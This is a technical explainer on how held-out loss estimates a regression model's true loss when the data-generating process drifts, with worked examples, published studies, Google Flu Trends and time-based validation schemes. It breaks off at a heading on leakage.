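# The true loss of a regression model when the data-generating process drifts

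## What the true loss is and when held-out data estimate it

A regression model predicts a number from a set of measurements, such as the price of a house from its size and location. An analyst fits the model to past examples with known outcomes, then uses it on new cases whose outcomes lie in the future. The model's true loss is the average error to expect on those new cases. Analysts can't compute it when they fit the model, so they usually estimate it by leaving some past examples out of the fitting and measuring the model's error on them.

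That check is sound if the later cases arise in the same way as the earlier ones, but often they don't. Prices rise, customers change, a sensor ages, and the distribution of the new data drifts away from that of the data used in the check. Most machine learning theory assumes a single fixed distribution for past and future data. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption rarely holds in practice.

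### Training loss, held-out loss and true loss

Example t, in time order, is a pair Z_t = (X_t, Y_t), where X_t is the input (the distance and hour of delivery t) and Y_t is the outcome (the minutes it took). Each pair is drawn from a probability law P_t, the generating process at time t, which may change over time. An analyst who has examples 1 to T sets n of them aside and fits a function f to the rest. The analyst then keeps f fixed and uses f(X_t) to predict Y_t for the next H examples, T+1 to T+H, which make up the production period.

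A loss function assigns a number to each prediction error. The usual choice for regression is squared error, (Y_t − f(X_t))². If a model predicts that a delivery will take 30 minutes and it takes 33, the squared error is 9, while the absolute error is 3. Squared error gives large errors far more weight, so a few of them can noticeably change the average loss, which affects the precision of the estimates below.

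The training loss is the average loss over the examples that went into fitting f. The held-out loss is the average over the n examples that did not. The true loss is an average of expectations over the production period:

true loss = (1/H) × the sum, over t = T+1 to T+H, of E[loss(f(X_t), Y_t)]

In each term, f is fixed and the expectation is over a new pair (X_t, Y_t) drawn from P_t. The result is a single number for this f and this production period. It differs from the average loss that the analyst will later compute from the H outcomes, because that average also depends on which cases happen to occur.

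The closest published definition to the formula above is the "prospective risk" in *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024), which is the expected average loss over an infinite future, given the data observed so far, with a different predictor allowed at each time step. An earlier paper with the same main title (2022) gives the version for a single time, the expected loss under P_t. Bai and colleagues weight each future loss, using weights that sum to one and never increase further into the future. With a fixed predictor and weights of 1/H on the first H steps and zero afterwards, this gives the formula above, except for the conditioning on observed data, which matters only when examples depend on one another.

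The true loss has several names. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use "generalization error", "risk" and "true error" interchangeably, and a teaching post, *Generalization Error and Empirical Risk*, also uses "true loss". These texts assume that the data distribution doesn't change, so their formulas have no average over t. According to the course text *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors*, "test error" can mean either an expectation or the average on a particular test set, depending on the author.

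A more troublesome ambiguity is that "generalization error" has two meanings. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the risk of one fitted model from the expected risk of the fitting method, averaged over all possible training sets of a given size. The true loss as defined here is of the first kind, which is what someone about to deploy a model wants to know. The two are nearly equal for many simple methods, but can differ substantially for flexible ones such as random forests with many inputs.

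### Why the training loss is too low

EPFL's *Supervised learning as loss minimization* gives an example with three points (x, y), (0, −1), (2, 4) and (2, 3), from a process whose mean outcome is 2x − 1. Least squares fits the line 2.25x − 1, which misses the points by 0, 0.5 and −0.5, for a training loss of 0.17. On the same points, the line 2x − 1 has squared errors of 0, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.33, twice the loss of the fitted line. But no predictor has a lower expected squared error on new data than 2x − 1, because it is the mean itself.

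Shalizi (2015), in *Evaluating Statistical Models*, splits the training loss of any candidate model into two parts, its true loss and a sampling fluctuation that averages zero. Fitting picks the candidate with the smallest sum. The chosen model is therefore likely to have a negative fluctuation, and its training loss is then lower than its true loss by the size of that fluctuation. In one of his simulations, the outcome is 5 times the input plus noise of variance 1, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best-fitting slope on 20 points was 5.53. The true loss of that slope is 1 + 0.53²/3, or about 1.09, against 1 for the correct slope, but 5.53 has the lower loss on those 20 points because it was chosen to minimize it.

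Training loss is a worse guide to true loss when the model is more flexible. Shalizi also took twenty points scattered around a parabola and fitted polynomials of order 0 to 9. The training loss fell as the order rose, as it must when each order includes all the polynomials of lower order. On 20,000 fresh points, the quadratic did best and the higher orders did much worse. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores every training outcome. Its training loss is zero if no input occurs twice, but it gives no useful prediction for a new input.

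Under squared error, if the noise has variance σ² and the analyst fits a least-squares model with d coefficients to N examples, the training loss is on average 2σ²d/N below the expected loss on fresh outcomes at the same inputs. For example, if the true relationship is linear, with σ² = 4, d = 10 and N = 100, the expected loss on fresh outcomes is 4 + 4 × 10/100 = 4.4, and the training loss averages 3.6. *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors* contains both formulas and a caution that the gap is larger when the inputs are also new.

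A large sample does not guarantee that the training loss is close to the true loss. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2025) attributes this to fitting the model to the same data on which its loss is then averaged. Averages converge to their expectations when the terms are independent draws of one quantity. The losses of a model fixed beforehand meet this condition. The losses on the fitting data do not, because changing any one example changes the model and therefore the loss on all the others. For a model of fixed complexity, the gap between training loss and true loss does shrink as the sample grows (the formula has N in the denominator), but how fast it shrinks depends on the model and cannot be determined from the training loss alone.

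### What independent and identically distributed data guarantee

Suppose that all examples, past and future, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), drawn from one distribution P, and that the held-out examples were not used to choose f. Every held-out loss then has the same expectation as every production loss. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so the expected value of the average held-out loss equals the true loss, which makes it an unbiased estimate. Lampert (2018) gives a line-by-line proof in *Statistical Machine Learning*.

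An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true loss in any one sample. Because the n held-out losses are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one loss divided by n, and this gives the size of the likely error. Say the delivery firm holds out 2,500 examples, and their squared errors have mean 4.0 and standard deviation 6.0. The standard error of the held-out loss is 6.0/√2,500 = 6.0/50 = 0.12. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the true loss runs from 3.76 to 4.24, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error between 1.94 and 2.06 minutes. Halving the standard error would take 10,000 examples.

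Squared errors commonly have a standard deviation larger than their mean. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, their squares have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 5.7.

The interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent terms approximately follows a bell curve. Intervals guaranteed without this approximation are wider. Chebyshev's inequality, which Lampert uses, needs only a bound on the variance of the losses. With a bound of 36, it gives ±0.54 at 95 per cent confidence instead of ±0.24. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tool in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, needs a bound on the loss itself. If no squared error can exceed 100, it gives ±2.7, which is almost useless here. With 2,500 examples, the bell-curve interval is the sensible one to report, but it can still mislead if the model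 makes rare, enormous errors. If none of these fall in the held-out sample, both the mean and the standard deviation will be too low, and nothing in the calculation will reveal this.

The condition on f is easy to break without noticing. An analyst who tries thirty settings of a model and keeps the one with the lowest held-out loss has used the held-out data for fitting, and Schmidt sees little difference in principle between that and ordinary training. Under Lampert's "use once" rule, the test set plays no part in any decision about the model, and the analyst chooses among settings with a separate sample. Analysts also commonly refit the model on all the data after the check. The extra examples usually help, but the function that goes into production is then different from the one whose loss they measured.

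The realised average loss in production also scatters around the true loss, with a standard deviation of 6.0/√400 = 0.30 if the firm makes 400 deliveries in that period. Even without drift, the difference between the held-out loss and the realised average then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, and a gap of 0.6 or more in either direction would occur roughly one time in sixteen. The error on a single prediction varies much more than an average does. Hult, Zachariah and Stoice (2023), in *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation*, fitted a model of Californian house values whose average absolute error on 150 held-out city blocks was around $35,000. A limit covering the error on one new block with 90 per cent probability had to be close to $80,000.

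### Exchangeability

The proof of unbiasedness requires only that a held-out example and a production example have the same distribution once f is fixed, which is weaker than the i.i.d. assumption. Exchangeability is sufficient for this. It means that the joint distribution of the held-out and future examples stays the same under any reordering of them. I.i.d. examples are exchangeable, and so are examples sampled without replacement from a finite population, as Hult and colleagues sampled their city blocks, even though those examples are not independent.

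In a small example, four losses (1, 3, 5 and 7) are split at random, with two going to the held-out sample and two to production. Over the six possible splits, the held-out and production averages both have a mean of 4, so the held-out average is an unbiased estimate. But the two averages are not independent. If the held-out losses are 1 and 3, which average 2, the production losses must be 5 and 7, which average 6.

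By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if one distribution were drawn at random and every example were then drawn independently from it. The held-out loss then estimates the loss under that distribution, which the production data also follow.

Data in time order are often not exchangeable. If traffic is getting worse, for example, last year's deliveries are not interchangeable with next year's. Picking the held-out examples at random from the past makes them exchangeable with the fitting examples but not with future ones, which is a reason to split by date instead.

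### Dependence makes the estimate less precise

Examples that follow one another in time tend to resemble one another. A snowy morning delays every delivery, and a model that ignores snow will have a run of large losses. Suppose the law P_t nevertheless stays the same throughout, so that snowy mornings are as common in production as in the record. Each held-out loss still has the right expectation, and the held-out loss remains centred on the true loss. (If held-out and fitting examples are close neighbours in time, f is no longer quite independent of the held-out sample, and the centring is only approximate.)

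The precision suffers, though. Let the correlation between losses k steps apart be 0.5 to the power k, the pattern of a first-order autocorrelation of 0.5. For a long sample, the variance of the average is the independent-data variance times

1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1 + 2 × 1 = 3

So 2,500 examples estimate the mean as precisely as about 833 (2,500/3) independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.12 to 0.21. For a first-order autocorrelation r, the divisor is (1 + r)/(1 − r). At r = 0.9 it is 19, and the 2,500 examples count as about 132. Here r is the autocorrelation of the losses, which can be weak even when the outcomes are strongly correlated, if the model captures most of the pattern.

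The definition of true loss still applies when a model predicts a sequence from its own past values, although the examples are then unavoidably dependent. Let X_t be the previous p values, Y_{t−1} to Y_{t−p}, and let Y_t be the next value. P_t is then the joint distribution of p + 1 consecutive values. If the sequence is stationary, meaning that its joint probabilities don't change over time, then P_t is constant, even though consecutive examples share most of their values.

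The true loss depends on how old the newest value in X_t is. De Silva and colleagues give the example of a sequence of zeros and ones that repeats its last value with probability 0.1 and switches with probability 0.9. For zeros and ones, squared error counts wrong predictions. The best prediction is wrong 10 per cent of the time when made from the previous value, 18 per cent from a value two steps old, and about 45 per cent from one ten steps old. Predicting the entire infinite future from today's value is no better than a coin toss on average. De Silva and colleagues therefore also consider a discounted loss, in which each step counts for 0.9 times the one before, and the best achievable value becomes 0.357. These losses differ even though the process is the same, so a held-out loss from one-step predictions doesn't estimate the relevant loss for a model that will have to predict ten steps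 ahead.

### Drift changes what there is to estimate

P_t itself can also change between the record and the production period, gradually, suddenly or with the seasons. Suppose roadworks add 2 minutes to every delivery during half of the production period, the model has no input for roadworks, and its errors previously averaged zero. The expected squared error is then 4 + 2² = 8 in the affected half and still 4 in the other half, so the true loss is their average, 6.0.

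The held-out loss of 4.0, with a standard error of 0.12, is a good estimate of what the loss would have been without the roadworks. A hundred times as many held-out examples would reduce the standard error to 0.012 but would not change the shortfall of 2.0. Dependence differs in practice because more data from the same process eventually improve the estimate.

Three bad months in a short record may be the start of a permanent change or one of the slow swings that a stationary but strongly autocorrelated process goes through every few years, and the two can be hard to tell apart. A longer record would help, but the analyst may not have one yet. De Silva and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption untestable. When the model is fitted, this is right for the part of the assumption that concerns the future, since the record contains no production data. But once outcomes arrive, an analyst can compare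 them with the record.

The held-out loss can still be an unbiased estimate of the true loss when P_t changes. The true loss is the expected loss under the average of the laws P_{T+1} to P_{T+H}, and the held-out loss is centred on the expected loss under the average of the laws at the held-out times. If those two averages are the same, the estimate is unbiased however much the law changes between steps. (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include a related result among their exercises, in which examples are drawn independently from a list of different laws and the guarantee holds for the average law.) In another of De Silva and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 with probability p at odd times and 1 − p at even times. With p = 0.2, a model that always predicts 0 is wrong 20 per cent of the time at odd steps and 80 per cent at even ones. Its loss on a held-out sample with equal numbers of both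 is about 50 per cent, and its expected loss in production is also 50 per cent.

The model in that example is still poor, since a predictor that alternated between 0 and 1 would be wrong only 20 per cent of the time. The model's held-out loss is accurate because odd and even steps occur in the same proportions before and after time T. If a delivery firm's held-out sample covers one winter and no summer, its mix of seasons does not match the mix after T, and collecting more winter deliveries will not correct this.

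## How drift separates held-out loss from true loss

A mismatch between past and future matters if it changes the model's expected loss. Under squared error, splitting that loss into two parts shows where a gap between held-out loss and true loss can come from.

### The squared-loss identity

At time t, the examples with input x have a mean outcome m_t(x), the regression function, and their outcomes scatter around it with variance σ_t²(x), the noise. The model's error on a new example is the sum of two pieces:

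Y − f(X) = [Y − m_t(X)] + [m_t(X) − f(X)]

Squaring the sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, which is twice the product of the pieces. For any given input, m_t(X) − f(X) is a fixed number and Y − m_t(X) averages zero, because m_t is the mean. The cross term therefore averages zero too, which leaves

expected loss at time t = E_t[σ_t²(X)] + E_t[(f(X) − m_t(X))²]

Both averages are over the inputs that occur at time t. The noise term is the loss of the best possible predictor, the regression function m_t. The other term is the model's excess loss, the average squared distance between its predictions and m_t.

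Held-out loss and true loss are both averages that depend on the noise variance, the regression function and the inputs, so a change in any of these can make the two losses differ.

The roadworks in the delivery example raised the loss from 4 to 8 by moving the regression function, and adding 2 minutes to every prediction brings it back to 4. Suppose the roadworks had instead made delivery times more erratic, raising the noise variance to 8 without changing the mean. The loss would still have been 8, but a better model could not have reduced it.

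The gap can also be negative if the noise falls or the inputs move to a region where the model fits well. If the noise variance falls by 1 while the excess loss rises by 1, the changes cancel and the average loss stays the same, even though the model now does worse relative to the best possible model.

### Kinds of shift

Covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs but not the distribution of outcomes given inputs, so m_t and σ_t² stay the same functions of x. Concept drift changes the distribution of outcomes given inputs, which can mean a new regression function, new noise or both. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses "concept shift" more narrowly, for changes in what the labels mean, such as regional differences in the names for soft drinks in the United States.

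Under label shift, the distribution of outcomes changes while the distribution of inputs given the outcome stays the same. The same chapter recommends this assumption where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. In a regression example, a sensor reads the true temperature plus an error of variance 1. If the true temperature follows N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then the best prediction from a reading x is x/2, with a loss of 0.5. If the temperature's mean then rises to 2, the sensor works as before, but the label shift changes both the distribution of readings and the regression function, which becomes 1 + x/2. The old formula now predicts 1 too low at every reading, so its loss rises to 0.5 + 1² = 1.5.

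Real changes can combine these types. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, gives definitions that cover regression as well as classification. A shift is factorizable if the ratio of the new joint density to the old one is a function of x times a function of y. It is a covariate shift if the function of y is constant, and a label shift if the function of x is constant. Any factorizable shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Many kinds of concept drift are not factorizable. In Example B below, the slope changes, so the density ratio contains a term in the product xy that prevents it from being factored this way. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) defines temporal shift as covariate, label and concept shift occurring together, which it assumes rather than measures.

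The types of drift differ in how easily they can be detected before outcomes arrive. If every outcome changes but the inputs don't, the new inputs look just like the old ones. A large change in the inputs can also be harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tables, tests both cases with a shift detector. Permuting the class labels made accuracy collapse, but on nearly every dataset the detector responded no more than it did without a shift. Changing the proportions of the classes barely affected accuracy, yet the detector responded wherever the change noticeably altered the inputs.

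### Example A: the inputs move

Suppose the outcome is x² plus noise of variance 1, the inputs follow N(0,1), and an analyst fits a straight line to a very large sample. Under N(0,1), x and x² are uncorrelated, so the best slope is 0. The best intercept is the mean of x², which is 1, and the model predicts 1 for every input. Its excess loss is the average of (x² − 1)², which is

E[x⁴] − 2E[x²] + 1 = 3 − 2 + 1 = 2

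Adding the noise gives a held-out loss of 3.

In production the inputs follow N(1,1), and the outcome is still x² plus the same noise. This gives E[x²] = 2 and E[x⁴] = 10, so the excess loss is 10 − 4 + 1 = 7 and the true loss is 8. The held-out loss is 5 too low, although only the input distribution has changed.

The model was inaccurate at large inputs even before the drift. At x = 2, it predicts 1, while the mean outcome is 4. Inputs above 2 made up only 2.3 per cent of the old data but make up 16 per cent of the new. The best line for the new inputs is 2x, which has a loss of 3 on them. Reweighting the old examples can bring the fitted line close to it.

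A correctly specified model, one whose family of candidates includes the regression function, would avoid the problem. With enough data, an analyst who fitted a quadratic would get f(x) = x². Then f(x) − m_t(x) is zero at every input, so the loss is 1 before and after the drift, regardless of which inputs are common.

This protection is slightly imperfect in a finite sample, because the fitted curve is less accurate where the training data are thin. For a least-squares quadratic fitted to N old examples, the expected squared error of the curve at x is approximately (1.5 + 0.5x⁴)/N. With N = 100, this averages 0.03 over the old inputs and 0.065 over the new ones, so the loss rises from 1.03 to about 1.07. The straight line's loss rises from 3 to 8.

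Covariate shift can change the loss of even a perfect predictor if the noise depends on the input. If the noise variance were 1 + x² instead of 1, its average would rise from 2 to 3 as the inputs shifted, regardless of f.

### Example B: the relationship moves

Now let the inputs follow N(0,1) throughout, with noise of variance 1. The mean outcome is 2x during the whole record, and an analyst with plenty of data fits f(x) = 2x. The held-out loss is 1, the lowest possible. After the fit, the slope moves by 0.05 per period. In the k-th production period it differs from 2 by 0.05k, and since E[x²] = 1, the expected loss is

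1 + (0.05k)² = 1 + 0.0025k²

The loss is 1.0025 in the first period and 2.0 in the twentieth. The average of k² for k from 1 to 20 is 143.5, so the true loss over 20 periods is 1 + 0.0025 × 143.5 ≈ 1.36.

The true loss is the same whether the slope rises or falls. It depends heavily on the length of the production period, because the excess loss grows with the square of the model's age. Doubling the period from 20 to 40 nearly quadruples the excess and brings the true loss to 2.38. The average loss over the first five periods is 1.03, so an analyst who watches only those periods will see little sign of the later increase.

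Steps of the same size raise the expected loss much less if they have no consistent direction. If the slope moves up or down by 0.05 at random each period, its expected squared distance from 2 after k periods is 0.0025k. The expected loss in the twentieth period is then 1.05, compared with 2.0 when every step goes in the same direction.

Drift affects even a correctly specified model. If the true relationship is a straight line in every period but its slope or intercept changes, a line fitted to past data will be wrong for the current period. Refitting on recent data can reverse some of the resulting increase in loss, but it leaves a smaller sample.

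### Attributing an increase in loss

Once some outcomes from production are available, an analyst can try to divide an increase in loss between changes in the inputs and changes in the outcomes given inputs, but the division is not always unique. Suppose the slope in Example B has reached 3 by the twentieth period, and the inputs have also moved to N(1,1). The model still predicts 2x, so its expected loss at input x was originally 1 and is now 1 + x². Since x² averages 2 over the new inputs, the loss has risen from 1 to 3.

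If the inputs change first, the loss stays at 1, and the change in slope then accounts for the entire increase of 2. If the slope changes first, the loss rises to 2, and the new inputs then add another 1. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) changes the inputs first and then searches for subgroups with especially large losses. In this example, the loss does not increase at x = 0 and increases by 4 at x = 2. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders.

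Any version that combines the old outcomes with the new inputs needs to know the old loss at those inputs, which the record cannot supply if it contains no such cases. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get round this by comparing the two periods only on inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new input densities, their shared distribution has a density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is small wherever either density is small. They then compute four averages:

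1. the old loss over the old inputs (1 in the example);
2. the old loss over the shared inputs (1);
3. the new loss over the shared inputs (2.1);
4. the new loss over the new inputs (3).

The step from 2 to 3 keeps the inputs fixed, so its increase of 1.1 comes from the changed outcomes. The other two steps change only the inputs and together add 0.9.

| Method | Increase assigned to inputs | Increase assigned to outcomes given inputs |
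|---|---|---|
| Change the inputs first | 0 | 2 |
| Change the outcomes first | 1 | 1 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shared distribution | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The analyst can avoid estimating the densities by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The analyst then weights each old example by its predicted probability of being new, and each new example by its predicted probability of being old. These weights are for samples of equal size, and there is a correction for unequal ones. At x = 3 in the example, the classifier should give a probability of 0.92 for "new", so an old example there gets a weight of 0.92 and a new one gets 0.08. This keeps the many new examples there from outweighing the few old ones.

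If the loss rises a lot between the old and the shared inputs, production has more of the cases that were already hard, and Cai and colleagues recommend reweighting the old data. If it rises a lot between the shared and the new inputs, the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent before, and they recommend collecting data on those cases. In Example A, their method attributes 0.2 of the increase to hard familiar cases, 0 to changed outcomes and 4.8 to unfamiliar cases.

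They also admit that the division between the two input steps can be somewhat arbitrary. More seriously, the method assigns 0.9 of the increase in the combined example to inputs, yet correcting the slope would remove all of it, because the last step measures the loss under the new outcomes. An increase labelled as input shift can therefore come from concept drift that raises the loss more at the new inputs.

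In one experiment, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicted who was employed with 70 per cent accuracy there and 61 per cent in Maryland. The inputs left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to a change in the distribution of outcomes given inputs, and adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70 per cent without any training data from that state. In another experiment, the training data had too many people aged 25 or under. The method attributed most of the drop to the change in the distribution of inputs, and reweighting raised the accuracy on the general population from 69 to 80 per cent. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the experimenters had to collect data on older people, which raised the accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent.

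If old and new inputs don't overlap at all, there is no shared distribution, and the usual measure of concept shift is undefined, as Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. They instead pair old inputs with nearby new ones, using entropic optimal transport, and average the distance between the outcome distributions within each pair. They can estimate this average from samples, and it gives an upper bound on the new loss. But the two inputs in each pair differ, so their outcome distributions can differ without any concept drift. In Example A, pairing each old input x with the new input x + 1 gives a concept shift of about 1.8, although the outcome distribution at each input never changed.

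### Which kind dominates in practice

The largest body of evidence on tabular data comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They trained classifiers on census and traffic data from one place or time, tested them on data from another, and used Cai and colleagues' method to break down the drop in accuracy. In 87 per cent of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, changes in the distribution of outcomes given inputs explained more than half of the fall. (The paper's introduction puts the share at 80 per cent.) When a classifier trained on taxi data from New York was tested on data from Bogotá, accuracy fell by 16.1 points, and the method attributed the entire fall to such changes.

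Liu and colleagues suspect that missing inputs are the reason. If a table leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, such as local economic conditions, and the distribution of that variable changes, then the relationship between the recorded inputs and the outcome changes too. The roadworks affect the delivery model in this way. Liu and colleagues expect less concept drift in image data because a photograph usually contains most of the information needed to label it.

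These results are limited evidence about drift over time, because most of the comparisons are between places. The main comparison over time, of public health insurance coverage in 2010 and 2017, showed the opposite pattern. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and only 13 per cent of that drop came from changed outcomes. The tasks are also all classification, whereas in regression with squared error a few large errors can dominate the loss.

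*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) expands the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in outcomes given inputs are still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed to be robust to shift do no better than ordinary ones. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tests a pretrained model for tables that had beaten older methods on data without shift. The paper recommends the model for small datasets and covariate shift, but reports that it deteriorated substantially under concept drift.

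Newer evidence on drift over time is thin. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses summary statistics, not a decomposition of the loss, to classify eight tasks on business records. It classifies four as having mainly covariate shift and four as having both covariate and concept shift. In six of the eight tasks, accuracy was higher on the later test data than on the validation data, in one case by 63 points. The paper attributes this to the common classes being even more common in the test periods. It is too early to conclude that either kind of shift dominates when the same process drifts over months or years.

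### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used the frequency of certain Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. It was meant to be faster than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which took about two weeks to appear. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google's estimate exceeded the CDC figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The estimate was more than 50 per cent too high in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the 2012–13 season it was more than double the CDC figure.

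Noise would not produce errors that are nearly all in one direction. In terms of the identity, f(x) − m_t(x) was positive for two years. Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine were a likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu, so the same search volume would correspond to fewer doctor visits. This would be concept drift caused by Google itself.

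They could not confirm this, because Google never published the 45 search terms in the model. But they found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors. The common explanation at the time was that alarming news stories had led healthy people to search for flu. They accept that this may have contributed in the 2012–13 season, but it doesn't explain more than two years of overestimates.

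To build the model, Google's engineers had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, and they had to remove by hand terms such as those about high school basketball, which has the same season as flu. The original version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season, and the engineers revised it that year. A model that has partly learned to detect winter can do well on held-out data from ordinary years, because winter and flu come together in those years.

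Comparing Google Flu Trends with a simple forecast from past CDC figures and the time of year would have revealed its later errors. The simple forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches still contained useful information. The system lacked regular correction against the CDC figures, which were available throughout.

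### How often models degrade with age

Google Flu Trends is famous because it failed, so it doesn't show how common such deterioration is. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) investigated this using 32 datasets and four kinds of regression model: ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients), random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. The models predicted the next day's weather or share price, the delay of a flight or the wait for a hospital examination. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, the researchers trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They divided the later mean squared error by the error at the time of training, which gave a ratio that starts near 1 and rises if the model degrades.

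One study reported degradation in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset it tested. Some models lost accuracy gradually, and others did well for a year or more and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error changed little while the spread between good and bad deployments grew. The error in predicting flight delays and hospital waits followed a yearly cycle, although the data had no visible seasons. On one weather dataset, a neural network's error was much more seasonal, with higher peaks, when the network was trained on three months of data instead of a full year.

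The 91 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often models degrade in general. The article gives no threshold for degradation, so the figure may include small increases. Of the 32 datasets, 15 cover American airports and 11 cover shares in large American companies. Delays at different airports tend to move together, as do the prices of different shares, so there are far fewer than 128 independent results. The researchers also kept only datasets without abrupt changes and models that initially explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance. Leaving out abrupt changes probably made degradation look milder than it is in practice.

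If P_t stayed constant, the expected loss of a fixed model could not change with its age, so there must have been some drift in the weather data that Vela and colleagues studied. They conclude that ageing is separate from drift, partly because a neural network broke down on these data while ridge regression remained accurate for years. A simpler reading, based on the identity, is that both models faced the same noise and the same regression function, and differed only in how far their predictions were from that function at the later inputs, as the straight line and the quadratic do in Example A. Their practical point still holds, since an analyst can't tell from the size of the drift alone how much a particular model's loss will rise.

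A clinical study, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), also found large differences between methods. On patients from a second hospital system, a model trained only on the most recent year lost 11.5 per cent of its initial performance within two years, while the study's own method, which prepares for future drift, lost 2.6 per cent. The method with the slowest long-term decline lost 1.8 per cent over eight years, but it started with the poorest worst-case performance. A ratio to initial performance, which Vela and colleagues also used, makes such a model look good because it measures the change in loss rather than its size.

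## Splitting past data to imitate deployment

Vela and colleagues could measure how their models' errors changed over time because they had data from long after each fit. An analyst about to deploy a model has only past data, but can treat a past date as the present, fit a model to the examples before it and score the model on the examples after it. The score is a good guide to the true loss if the drift across that date resembles the drift after deployment.

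### Five ways to split a record

A variant of Example B shows how the common methods differ. The slope again rises by 0.05 per period, but now it rises throughout the record as well as afterwards. The record has 20 periods with plenty of data in each, and the model will be used for the next five.

A line fitted to several periods has the average of their slopes. A line fitted to the whole record therefore has the slope that was correct halfway through, at period 10.5, and its expected loss in period k is 1 + 0.0025(k − 10.5)². Over periods 21 to 25, that loss averages 1.40.

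| Method | Periods used for fitting | Periods used for scoring | Estimate | True loss of the model put into use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | a random sample from all 20 | the remaining examples | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| Single split by date | 1–15 | 16–20 | 1.26 | 1.40 |
| Rolling origin, all past data | 1–5, then 1–10, then 1–15 | the next five each time | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| Rolling origin, latest five periods | 1–5, then 6–10, then 11–15 | the next five each time | 1.07 | 1.07 |
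| Four blocked folds | the other 15 | each block of five in turn | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Latest five periods, with a gap of five | 1–5, then 6–10 | 11–15, then 16–20 | 1.26 | 1.07 |

In random cross-validation, the analyst shuffles the examples, divides them into equal groups called folds, and fits one model for each fold, leaving that fold out. Each example is then scored with the model fitted without it. This imitates filling in missing rows scattered through the record. In the example, no scored period is more than 9.5 periods from the middle of the record, while the production periods are 10.5 to 14.5 away, so the estimated loss is much too low.

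A single split by date imitates one deployment at one past date. Its estimate of 1.26 is closer, but it is for the line fitted to periods 1–15, which the analyst will probably not use. Most analysts refit on the whole record before deployment, and here the refitted line has a true loss of 1.40. If the earlier line were deployed unchanged, its true loss would be 1.57, because its newest data would already be five periods old. The estimate also depends on whether the last five periods include something unusual, such as a strike or a very mild winter.

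Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the dated split at several dates and scores each fit over the same length of time, called the horizon. The horizon should match how long the model will be in use before its next refit. When each fit uses all the past data, the three scores in the example are 1.07, 1.15 and 1.26. Their average is below the true loss, but the scores rise steadily, and the next number in the sequence is 1.40. When each fit uses only the latest five periods, every score is 1.07, which is also the true loss. The scores match the true loss because the drift was steady and each past fit used data of the same amount and age as the final fit. In practice, the early fits may have too little data, and scores from overlapping data are not independent.

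Blocked cross-validation doesn't shuffle the data, so each fold is an unbroken stretch of time. Neighbouring examples mostly stay together, but the model for a middle block learns from data on both sides of it, which imitates filling a gap in the record. In the example, the loss is 1.03 on the two middle blocks and 1.26 on the two end blocks. The first block tests how well the model predicts the past from the future. Its loss is the same as for predicting the future from the past only because this drift is symmetric.

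A gap between fitting and scoring can reduce the dependence between the last fitting examples and the first scored ones, which may be affected by the same snowstorm. A variant of blocked cross-validation called hv-blocked does this by dropping the neighbours on both sides of each block. The gap can also imitate a real delay. A bank may learn only weeks later which payments were fraudulent, so its newest usable outcomes are weeks old when a model goes live. If there is no such delay, the gap makes the estimate too high, as in the last row of the table.

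### Leakage

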